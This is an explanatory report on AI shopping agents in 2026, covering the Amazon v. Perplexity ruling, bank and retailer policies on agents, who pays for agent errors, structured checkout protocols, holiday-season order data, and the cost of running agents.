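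A shop may block agents to keep out fraudsters, which benefits customers, or to protect its advertising, which does little for them. It can cite security in both cases, so its stated reason is weak evidence of its motive.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal test so far concerns Perplexity's browser Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

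On 9 March 2026 the first court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, and that permission from the account's owner was not enough, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

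On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the computer fraud law to agents of this kind, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges held that the user accesses Amazon, using Comet as a tool.

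Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling takes away website owners' control over their sites (EcomCrew, *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*). Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

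The judges who overturned Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether agents could create liability in other ways, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. They were deciding on a temporary order, and the lawsuit is not settled. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes further than the ruling when it concludes that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers might get a different answer, because those servers do contact the shop.

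For customers, the more important limit is that the ruling didn't order Amazon to serve anyone. It only stopped Amazon from using one law to keep Comet out, so Amazon could still try to block the agent with a CAPTCHA.

### Banks and card companies

A shop may accept an agent, but the customer's bank may then refuse the payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 major US banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts and removing them. That month, Royal Bank of Canada blocked outside personal agents from its online banking altogether, citing fraud, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

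Those measures concern agents that log in to a bank, which a shopping agent rarely needs to do. JPMorgan Chase, however, blocks purchases by agents that have been given a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The same agent could therefore buy a television from a shop with one customer's card and fail to buy it from the same shop with another's.

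Other banks have put the risk on the customer. Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to share their passwords with AI assistants, Keverenge reported in October (*Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, 2026). The bank said it could hold customers responsible for what an agent did with access they had granted, subject to consumer protection law. Citi added a caution about outside agents to its user agreement in November (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026), and Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

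American Express issued a notice in November about agents that sign in with customers' credentials. The company already had a plan to cover customers for agents' mistakes, but the plan applies only to agents that their developers have registered with American Express. An agent that logs in as the customer would normally not be covered.

### Which retailers admit agents

Many large retailers now sell through AI assistants, but most do it with their own app inside the assistant, which is different from letting any agent browse their website.

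| Company | Position reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Refused Perplexity's agent and went to court to keep it out |
| Walmart | Sells through its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google Gemini |
| Target, Instacart, Expedia, Booking.com | Take purchases from ChatGPT users through their own apps |
| Etsy | Was building its own ChatGPT app in March |
| Sephora | Was launching a ChatGPT app in March, with checkout to follow |
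| Lastminute.com, Frasers, BrickDepot | Have accepted purchases at their own checkouts from agents that use Visa's system |

In July, Visa announced the purchases in the last row. According to Payment Expert's *Why merchants were a missing link for Visa’s agentic commerce future* (2026), they were the first live agent purchases on the sites of independent European shops, after earlier trials in controlled storefronts. A few completed orders show that these shops can admit agents, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent gets through.

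An app lets the retailer control what the customer sees, which a spokesperson for Etsy gave as a reason for building one, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026). The customer loses some independence as a result. If someone wants the cheapest 55-inch television from any shop, an assistant that Walmart runs inside ChatGPT is a poor substitute for an agent that can compare Walmart with its competitors.

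### Who pays for the wrong television

If the shop sends a faulty television, the customer can return it or dispute the charge with the card company, even if an agent placed the order. It is harder to decide who should pay when the shop made no mistake but the agent ordered the wrong set.

| What went wrong | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The shop sent a faulty item, or not the one on the order | The shop |
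| The agent chose badly and the customer approved the order | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
| A registered agent departed from a recorded instruction | American Express, if its planned cover applies |
| An agent with the customer's password or card number paid for something the customer didn't want | Unclear, though several banks point to the customer |

US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50. For the last row, it is unclear whether a charge counts as unauthorised when the customer gave the agent the card and told it to shop. A customer who handed a card to a friend would have a weak claim of fraud if the friend bought the wrong thing.

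American Express has made the most specific offer. In April 2026 it released tools for developers of shopping agents and pledged to pay for agents' mistakes, Kubinec (2026) reported in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this cover as a future service for US cards. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a record of the customer's request, confirmed by the customer. Before claiming, the customer must try to return the item. If the purchase did not match the recorded request, the cover includes the full price and other reasonable costs.

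Claims may fail when the request uses wording that nobody can check objectively, such as "best" or "really nice", the examples given in the terms. "A 55-inch television for under $600" would qualify, because anyone can see that a 43-inch set doesn't match it, but "Buy me a good TV" probably would not. The cover is weakest for the vague requests that agents are most likely to get wrong.

Cover like this can still make delegation much more attractive. In the earlier example of a non-refundable flight, an error cost $400 and the agent needed a 98% success rate. If a card company refunds every mistake and the customer loses only $20 worth of time on the claim, the required rate falls to 73%. But if the company rejects one claim in four, the average loss is $120 and the required rate is 94%, so a customer who can't predict which claims will succeed should be almost as cautious as one without cover.

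### What the customer's approval settles

On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which works with its personal agents, called dots. The customer adds a card once, then approves every purchase by reviewing the items, the total and the card and passing a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network supplies a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes.

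The approval is good evidence that the cardholder was present and agreed to pay that amount for those items. It should settle most disputes about whether a stranger used the card. It also stops an agent from spending money on its own, which matters to people. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase.

A fingerprint scan can't show that the television fits the alcove or that the agent looked at a cheaper one. The customer sees only the result of the search, so they won't learn about a good set that the agent skipped on page two. The scan also doesn't show that the customer read the summary carefully, and few people will keep checking after twenty correct orders of coffee and soap.

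Approving a purchase may even weaken a customer's later complaint. Suppose someone asks for a 55-inch television, the agent puts a 43-inch one in the basket, and the customer approves it without noticing. The agent made an error if the card company treats the original request as the customer's instruction, but not if it treats the approved basket as the instruction. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists the wrong size among the mistakes that could occur once agents buy without a second approval, which suggests that Amex's protection will matter most when nobody checks the basket. Customers would be better off if the record kept both the request and the approved basket.

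OpenAI says that customers keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and that shops still handle returns. This preserves shoppers' existing rights but doesn't promise compensation for an agent's bad choice.

The limits on approval may also loosen. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases. For now, the customer gives final authorisation, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). That report, from 4 December, also says the wallet was spreading from ChatGPT's Pro subscribers to Plus subscribers with American Express cards.

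### Structured checkout, step by step

ChatGPT Wallet changes how the agent pays, but the shop can keep its existing checkout. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses to make sure that their websites don't block agents inadvertently and that their fraud systems recognise legitimate purchases. Structured checkout goes further and replaces the pages themselves with an exchange of data. The television order from the first section would go roughly like this:

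1. **Product data.** The shop publishes a list of its products in a fixed format, with the price, stock, delivery times and return terms. The 43-inch, 55-inch and 65-inch sets have separate product numbers, so the agent can't buy the wrong one because a page opened with another size selected.
2. **Basket.** The agent sends the product number, the quantity and the delivery address. The shop replies with each item and charge, including tax and delivery. The agent learns at once that the $589 set costs $619 delivered, and a preselected warranty would show up as a separate line.
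3. **Authorisation.** The customer sees the basket and approves it, or has approved a rule in advance, such as a spending limit. The system keeps a record of this.
4. **Limited payment credential.** A payment company issues a token, which is a stand-in for the card. The token can be valid for only one shop, up to $619, and for a short time. A thief who stole it could do little with it.
5. **Order.** The agent sends the token to the shop, which charges it and returns an order number or a specific error, such as "out of stock". If the reply is slow, the agent can repeat the request with the same reference number, and the shop will recognise the duplicate and not ship a second television.

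None of these steps involves finding a button or closing a pop-up. The shop has also chosen to receive the agent's order, so it has little reason to show it a CAPTCHA.

The fourth step exists in a cruder form on ordinary websites, where agents can enter a single-use virtual card from the payments company Stripe in a normal payment form. Merchants complain that card networks class these cards as commercial and charge more to accept them, according to PYMNTS's report on JPMorgan. A shop may therefore have a reason to refuse even a secure payment from an agent.

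### The main schemes

Several groups of companies have published standards for parts of this process. Their names are similar, but many of them do different jobs.

| Scheme | Main backer | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | How an assistant opens a basket with a shop, changes it, passes on a payment token and places the order |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google | How agents and shops exchange product, basket and order data |
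| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | Signed records of what the customer authorised, which shops and payment companies can check |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | How an agent proves to a shop that it is a verified agent |
| Agentic Commerce Experiences | American Express | Registering agents, recording the customer's request and issuing payment tokens |
| WebMCP | Browser developers | How a web page describes its functions to an agent in the browser |

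The first two overlap the most, so a shop that wants orders from both ChatGPT and Gemini may have to support both. The others can work alongside them. Visa says its Trusted Agent Protocol is compatible with both, since it has a separate purpose, which is to identify the agent to the shop. The agent attaches a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key could have produced, and the shop checks it against a list of verified agents. The shop's security system then no longer has to rely on the visitor's behaviour to judge whether it is a fraudster.

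WebMCP keeps the agent on the shop's own website. The page lists functions the agent can call, such as "add to basket", and the information each one needs. The agent calls the function directly instead of looking for a button, and the customer can watch the page change. Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses, extended this approach to checkout in September 2026. This could be the easiest route for a small shop, which wouldn't have to build a separate connection for each AI company.

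The American Banker opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* argues that no single scheme will be enough, because agents run on several AI platforms, shops use different security suppliers, and customers hold cards from different banks. This is the problem of the four parties again, since a signature the shop accepts is no help if the customer's bank doesn't recognise it.

Signatures should reduce accidental blocking, but they also make it easier for shops to block particular agents on purpose. A shop can use them to admit ChatGPT and turn away a competitor, or to admit every large company's agent and block one that a hobbyist runs with OpenClaw. Payment Expert notes that shops keep control over how verified agents use their sites.

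### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's first attempt at structured checkout, Instant Checkout, failed commercially. It launched on 29 September 2025 and let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and the customer had to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products.

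By March 2026, OpenAI had given up on Instant Checkout. Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, and OpenAI had not built a system for collecting US state sales taxes. Purchases moved to retailers' own apps. OpenAI focused on helping people find and compare products before it returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

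Walmart's results are the best published evidence on how customers responded. Walmart executive Daniel Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was about a third as high inside ChatGPT as when users clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Walmart released only this ratio, not the rates themselves.

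Search Engine Land's *Walmart* interprets the result as a sign that shopping through agents isn't ready to replace ordinary shopping. That may be right, but the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. People who click through to a shop may already be more interested in buying, and the products sold in the chat may have differed from those that required a click. Walmart also has a reason to prefer its own site, where it controls the whole visit. Even so, a threefold gap is large, and Walmart acted on it. According to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, Danker called the experience unsatisfying, and the company ended the trial and put Sparky into ChatGPT and Gemini.

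The figure is weak evidence of whether agents can complete a checkout. Instant Checkout didn't require an agent to click through web pages, and a person approved each purchase, so a low conversion rate mostly means that people chose not to buy. They may have wanted to see more pictures, or to add other things to the order and pay for delivery once.

### How much of the problem this removes

Supporters of structured checkout have a good case that it would fix a weakness in how agents shop. Herron told PYMNTS that an agent on a website built for people meets "about a 70% failure somewhere in that purchasing pathway". Visa sells structured checkout, and Herron didn't explain how the company arrived at that figure. The figure is close to the failure rate of the best model in the first ClawBench study, but the best later runs failed much less often. Structured checkout would bypass many of the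 bot checks, login pages and awkward forms that stopped agents in that test.

By a rough calculation, an agent that chose products as well as the best models in Visa's shopping test, and checked out as reliably as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on ClawBench, would get the right product to the customer about 51% of the time. With a structured checkout that never failed, the success rate would rise to 82%. For an average model in Visa's test, it would rise from 36% to 57%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from misunderstanding the customer or choosing badly.

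Cleaner data would not necessarily improve those choices, since Allouah and colleagues found that position bias persisted when models received the products as plain data. Shops may also leave details out of their product feeds. If a feed doesn't list which picture formats a television supports, the agent can't match it to the family's videos. Even a complete feed wouldn't help if the customer never mentioned the videos.

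The estimate of 82% also assumes that every shop takes part. A study by Visa and PYMNTS found that only about 15% of merchants have machine-readable catalogues. These probably include many of the largest shops, so their share of sales is likely to be higher. If structured checkout handled half of a customer's orders and the agent had to use ordinary web pages for the rest, the first agent's success rate would be about 67%. The orders left to web pages would tend to be the harder ones, such as those from a local restaurant or a specialist shop with an old website. A payment standard also doesn't help with rental or job applications, which aren't purchases.

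The other large gap is returns, which OpenAI leaves to each business. A customer whose agent bought the wrong television may still have to find the shop's returns page, choose a reason from a menu, print a label and wait at home for a courier.

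## What happened when browsing and shopping agents were released

By the 2026 holiday season, people could have an agent from Meta, xAI, OpenAI or Google make purchases for them, and payment and fraud-prevention companies had begun counting these orders. Unlike any benchmark, the counts cover real customers spending real money. But they include only completed orders, so they leave out every attempt that ended because a page got stuck or the customer gave up and shopped by hand.

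### OpenAI's agent and the end of Atlas

OpenAI has kept its browsing agent but changed the product that includes it several times. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in summer 2025, and the Atlas browser followed in October. Chief executive Sam Altman called AI a "rare once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink the browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Only paying subscribers could use the agent in Atlas, and at first only on Macs.

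According to OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI puts ChatGPT into Atlas browser in bid to rethink web*, the agent could research a meal plan, list the ingredients and put the groceries in a basket "ready for delivery". The promised task ended with a full basket, just before the point where OpenAI's rules require an agent to ask for approval.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it had reduced the agent's "laziness" so that it would persist longer with tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails (*ChatGPT Atlas*, 2026). So the agent had been giving up too early on users' tasks, much as GPT-5.4 did on ClawBench.

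Atlas is no longer available. On 9 July 2026, James Sun of OpenAI announced that the company was discontinuing the browser, according to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026). OpenAI set 9 August as the day it would stop working, less than ten months after launch.

OpenAI discontinued the Atlas browser but kept its agent, so the closure is not clear evidence that the agent failed. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that Atlas's features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser for agents, and an extension for other browsers. By October the extension could fill in forms, send messages and download files on websites, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT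 app* (Bonifacic, 2026) had called the closure a change of strategy, and the October update supports that view. OpenAI may have closed Atlas because people didn't want to switch browsers.

Perplexity still offers Comet, and Anthropic still offers Claude in Chrome. Amazon has Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' websites for customers in Amazon's app, though Amazon tries to keep other companies' agents out of its own shop. In September 2026, Forestell listed Buy for Me among the services people could already use.

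### Muse's first holiday season

Meta introduced Muse, a free personal agent, in September 2026. By late November, Muse was placing more than half of the agent orders seen by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts an order only if the agent did everything from finding the product to paying for it.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November | Average order since 1 September | How it checks out |
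|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | The shop's pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | The shop's pages |
| ChatGPT | 18% | $238 | Structured checkout |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | The shop's pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | $235 | The shop's pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Structured checkout |

ChatGPT appears twice because OpenAI offers two ways to buy. One of them, the agent that succeeded Operator and uses a shop's web pages, accounts for only 2% of orders.

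As the table's last column shows, the share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders grew about 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November, so orders through ordinary pages must have grown roughly 85-fold, and those through structured checkout roughly fourfold. Some of that growth is the normal Black Friday rush. Still, orders through ordinary pages have so far grown much faster than those through structured checkout, which was supposed to spare agents from operating pages made for people.

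Forter's data is the best evidence from everyday use that computer-use agents can get through a live checkout. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because failed purchases wouldn't appear in it. Shops that block agents outright would contribute no orders. Forter also sells services that help shops tell good agents from fraudsters, so it gains if shops think agents are important.

### Using AI to research a purchase

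Reports on AI shopping often combine research, website visits and orders placed by agents. Someone who asks a chatbot which 55-inch television is best for games, then drives to a shop and buys it, has used AI for research. If they instead click a link in the chatbot's answer, the shop's website records a visit referred by an AI service. An agent has placed an order only if they tell it to buy the television and it does.

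Research is by far the most common use of AI in shopping. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey by the marketing company Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping, most commonly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. In a Harris poll of 2,065 people for Visa in May, 72% had used an AI assistant to discover products.

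*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives a lower figure of 54% for adults who have used AI for at least one shopping task. The wording of the question clearly affects the result a lot. Visa's research in October 2025 put the share at 47%, according to Digital Commerce 360, so use seems to have grown steadily but not dramatically.

### Visits that AI sends to shops

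Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts visits to US retail sites by people who click a link in an AI chat service or browser. On Cyber Monday 2026, these visits were up 91% from 2025 and 1,373% from 2024. These figures imply that visits grew almost eightfold in the first year and almost doubled in the second. Salesforce, which counts visits separately, measured a 67% rise in US traffic from AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

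Adobe found that visits from AI assistants ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often in 2025, and brought in about twice as much revenue per visit. AI didn't necessarily persuade these visitors to buy. Someone who has already compared televisions in a chat and clicks through to one of them is closer to a decision than someone who taps on an advertisement.

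AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, Wahba reports, citing the consultancy Bain's analysis of data from the web-traffic company Similarweb. If the share were 1% and those visits led to purchases 72% more often than other visits, AI links would account for about 1.7% of online orders, nearly all of them placed by people rather than agents.

Retailers have trouble telling whether an agent's visit led to a sale. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who discovers a new retailer by having an agent compare products, then completes the purchase somewhere else. The retailer may see both the agent's visit and the sale but have nothing to connect them.

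That uncertainty allows very large totals, including two that are not counts of orders placed by agents. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* counts any purchase that AI influenced. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projected that "AI-driven commerce" would make up roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026, or just under $50 billion.

### Orders that agents placed

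Four companies have published figures that come closer. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the figures from Shopify and Bain. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) gives Stripe's figure, citing the New York Times.

| Company | Figure for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forter | 197 times the 2025 peak season | Agent orders at merchants in its network, 26–30 November |
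| Shopify | 3.3 times a year earlier | Sales through AI agents in its Shop app, Black Friday morning |
| Stripe | $20 million | Orders by agents using its Link wallet, Black Friday to Cyber Monday |
| Bain | 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value | Estimate for online shopping worldwide |

The multiples give little indication of total orders or sales. If Forter's merchants received ten agent orders in the 2025 season, a 197-fold increase would bring them to only 1,970. Forter doesn't publish the starting number, and Shopify gave no dollar figure. Shopify had reported even faster growth the year before, telling investors that AI orders were up elevenfold, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. In November 2026, Shopify also told investors that AI traffic was up 2.6 times and orders 3.3 times, but the order figure may include people who clicked a link and completed the purchase themselves.

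Stripe's figure is the most concrete. The $20 million is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments the company processed over the same weekend in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one wallet against everything Stripe handles. But even if agents had spent ten times as much through Stripe's other channels, their share would have been only about half a percent.

Retailers have reported similar results. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales, and the head of Kohl's said much the same in October.

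The sources disagree about how much people spend per order through agents. Bain's two percentages imply that the average agent order is worth half as much as other orders. On Forter's network, the average agent order during the holiday season was $218, more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, and Bain's estimate is global.

If Forter's merchants are typical, people use agents for expensive purchases as well as everyday goods. Since September, 28% of agent orders at those merchants have been for more than $200, and the average travel order was $509. An agent needs a high success rate to be worth using for purchases like these, unless the customer checks the order first.

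### Visa's forecast for 2026

In December 2025, Visa predicted that agents would complete millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Rubail Birwadker, a senior vice president at Visa, said agents would go beyond assisting with shopping in 2026: "they will complete your purchases." At the time, Visa and its partners had completed only hundreds of purchases through agents.

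The prediction has probably come true. Adobe put US online spending for the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday at $48.6 billion. If agents accounted for 0.2% of that, as in Bain's worldwide estimate, they spent about $97 million. At Forter's average of $218 an order, they would have placed about 450,000 orders. If their orders were half the size of ordinary ones, as Bain's percentages imply, the total would be closer to two million. Either way, agents would very likely pass a few million purchases worldwide over a full season.

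But "millions" was easy to reach in a market this large. If Bain is right, 249 of every 250 online purchases still happened without an agent, so Birwadker's stronger claim was wrong for nearly everyone. Visa had also suggested that the 2025 season might mark the end of traditional checkout for many consumers. By September 2026 Forestell was more modest, writing that the reality had "not caught up with the potential" and that most systems in use still kept a person involved in the purchase.

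### What an agent costs, and how long it takes

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can be impractical if it is slow or expensive. Browser Use, which makes a popular harness, reports the speed and cost of one strong model in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*. Its test has 100 tasks on live websites, such as searching, extracting information and filling in forms. Claude Fable 5 passed 80, 12 more than the next-best model, GPT-5.5. The run cost $580.87, or $5.81 per task and $7.26 per success. An average task took 6 minutes and 53 seconds.

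A person typically needed about four and a half minutes for a ClawBench purchase or booking. That time is worth $1.50 to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. At $5.81, the agent is worth paying for only if the person's time is worth more than about $77 an hour, even if it never fails. The comparison is rough because the $5.81 comes from different tasks. At the same price, the agent would be cheap for a research job that would take a person an hour.

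The extra minutes matter less than the price, because a person can do something else while the agent works. The time they save depends on how much of their attention the agent still takes. If they spend two minutes writing the request and checking the basket, the agent saves them two and a half minutes on a typical purchase, worth 83 cents at $20 an hour. The saving disappears if they also have to solve a CAPTCHA or return the wrong television.

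Price looks like the easier problem to fix. Fable 5 cost far more than any other model in the test and was slower than GPT-5.5. On ClawBench, some cheaper models cost about $3 per success, though they succeeded less often. A better harness can also lower costs. StateAct cut the cost of long computer tasks by almost 90% with the same model.

Accuracy is harder to improve by spending more. Only four of Fable 5's 20 failures were timeouts. In the other 16, it finished with a result that the grader judged wrong, though some of those results looked plausible. Running a second model helps only partly. Fable 5 failed nine of the 32 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, so at least one of the two models passed 91 tasks, but a customer with two different answers would still have to work out which was right.

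Most shoppers don't see the cost of each run. Muse is free, and Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to Landymore. If each successful Muse purchase cost Meta as much as Browser Use paid per success with Fable 5, Meta would need a fee of about 3.2% on an average order of $229. Meta runs its own models and probably pays much less, but even a $1 cost would be hard to recover on a $10 order of soap.

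### Narrow jobs

Agents are better suited to narrow, repeated jobs. An agent that always works on the same site runs into fewer unexpected situations, and a business can specify exactly what a correct result looks like. Agents' failures also cluster on particular tasks, so a company could find out which of its own tasks an agent always completes and hand over only those.

Forestell argues that businesses will adopt agents before consumers do, and names purchasing, registering suppliers, invoicing and matching payments to records as some of the first large-scale uses. In these jobs the buyer and seller already know each other and have agreed on prices and rules, so nobody has to guess what a vague request like "a good TV" means.

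In one of Visa's early pilots, the finance company Ramp used Visa's system to automate business bill payments. In another, an agent that recommends products from Consumer Reports used a browser to buy a pair of Bose headphones. Both pilots took place in controlled conditions. Neither Forestell nor Digital Commerce 360 gives a success rate for any of this work, so "dependable" is still mostly the companies' own description.

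Retailers also use agents for customer service. Salesforce reports that over the 2025 holidays, agents took 142% more actions for customers, including changing delivery addresses and starting returns, than in the previous two months. The shop typically runs these agents and gives them direct access to its order records, so they don't have to navigate web pages. Their growth is a good sign for narrow tasks, but it is weak evidence about how well computer-use agents work.

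### Why so few people use them

A share of 0.4% doesn't prove that agents don't work, because even a careful shopper looks at dozens of pages for every payment. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found a similar pattern from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, when 83% of agent activity was on product and search pages and only a little over 2% was at payment and checkout. If an agent took 64 steps to buy a television and one or two of them were at the payment stage, the payment share would be about 2% even if the agent always succeeded.

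People may avoid agents even when they work well. Visa's survey found that many people don't trust AI with payments. Some also don't see the point of using an agent. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, said that agents can solve shopping, "but it's not really a problem to be solved." Many people enjoy choosing a television. Webster (2026) argues in *Agentic Commerce Needs Its Febreze Moment* that companies are selling the technology when they should be selling a reward that customers want.

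Some people can't use an agent where they shop. Amazon, eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's limit or block what agents can do, according to Ehsan. The most popular agent had also been out for only about two months by Black Friday.

Technical failure can't explain all of the shortfall, because most people aren't asking agents to buy things. Suppose agents complete only a third of the purchases people ask for, which is roughly the best result in the first ClawBench study. If every attempt had succeeded, agents' share of online transactions would have risen from 0.4% to 1.2%. Some people may have stopped asking after an early failure, or after hearing about someone else's, so better agents would probably attract more attempts, but it's impossible to tell from the order figures how many.

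Repeat use would be better evidence of whether these agents work than a growth rate of 197 times. A customer whose agent bought the wrong size, or got stuck and wasted 20 minutes, is unlikely to try again. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said that consumers who use agents "seem to like it so far and seem to be coming back", which would be unlikely if the agents failed most of the time. However, Stripe has an interest in saying so, and the quoted comments give no figure. It would help if Stripe published the share of first-time users who placed a second order and the share of agents' orders that customers returned or disputed.
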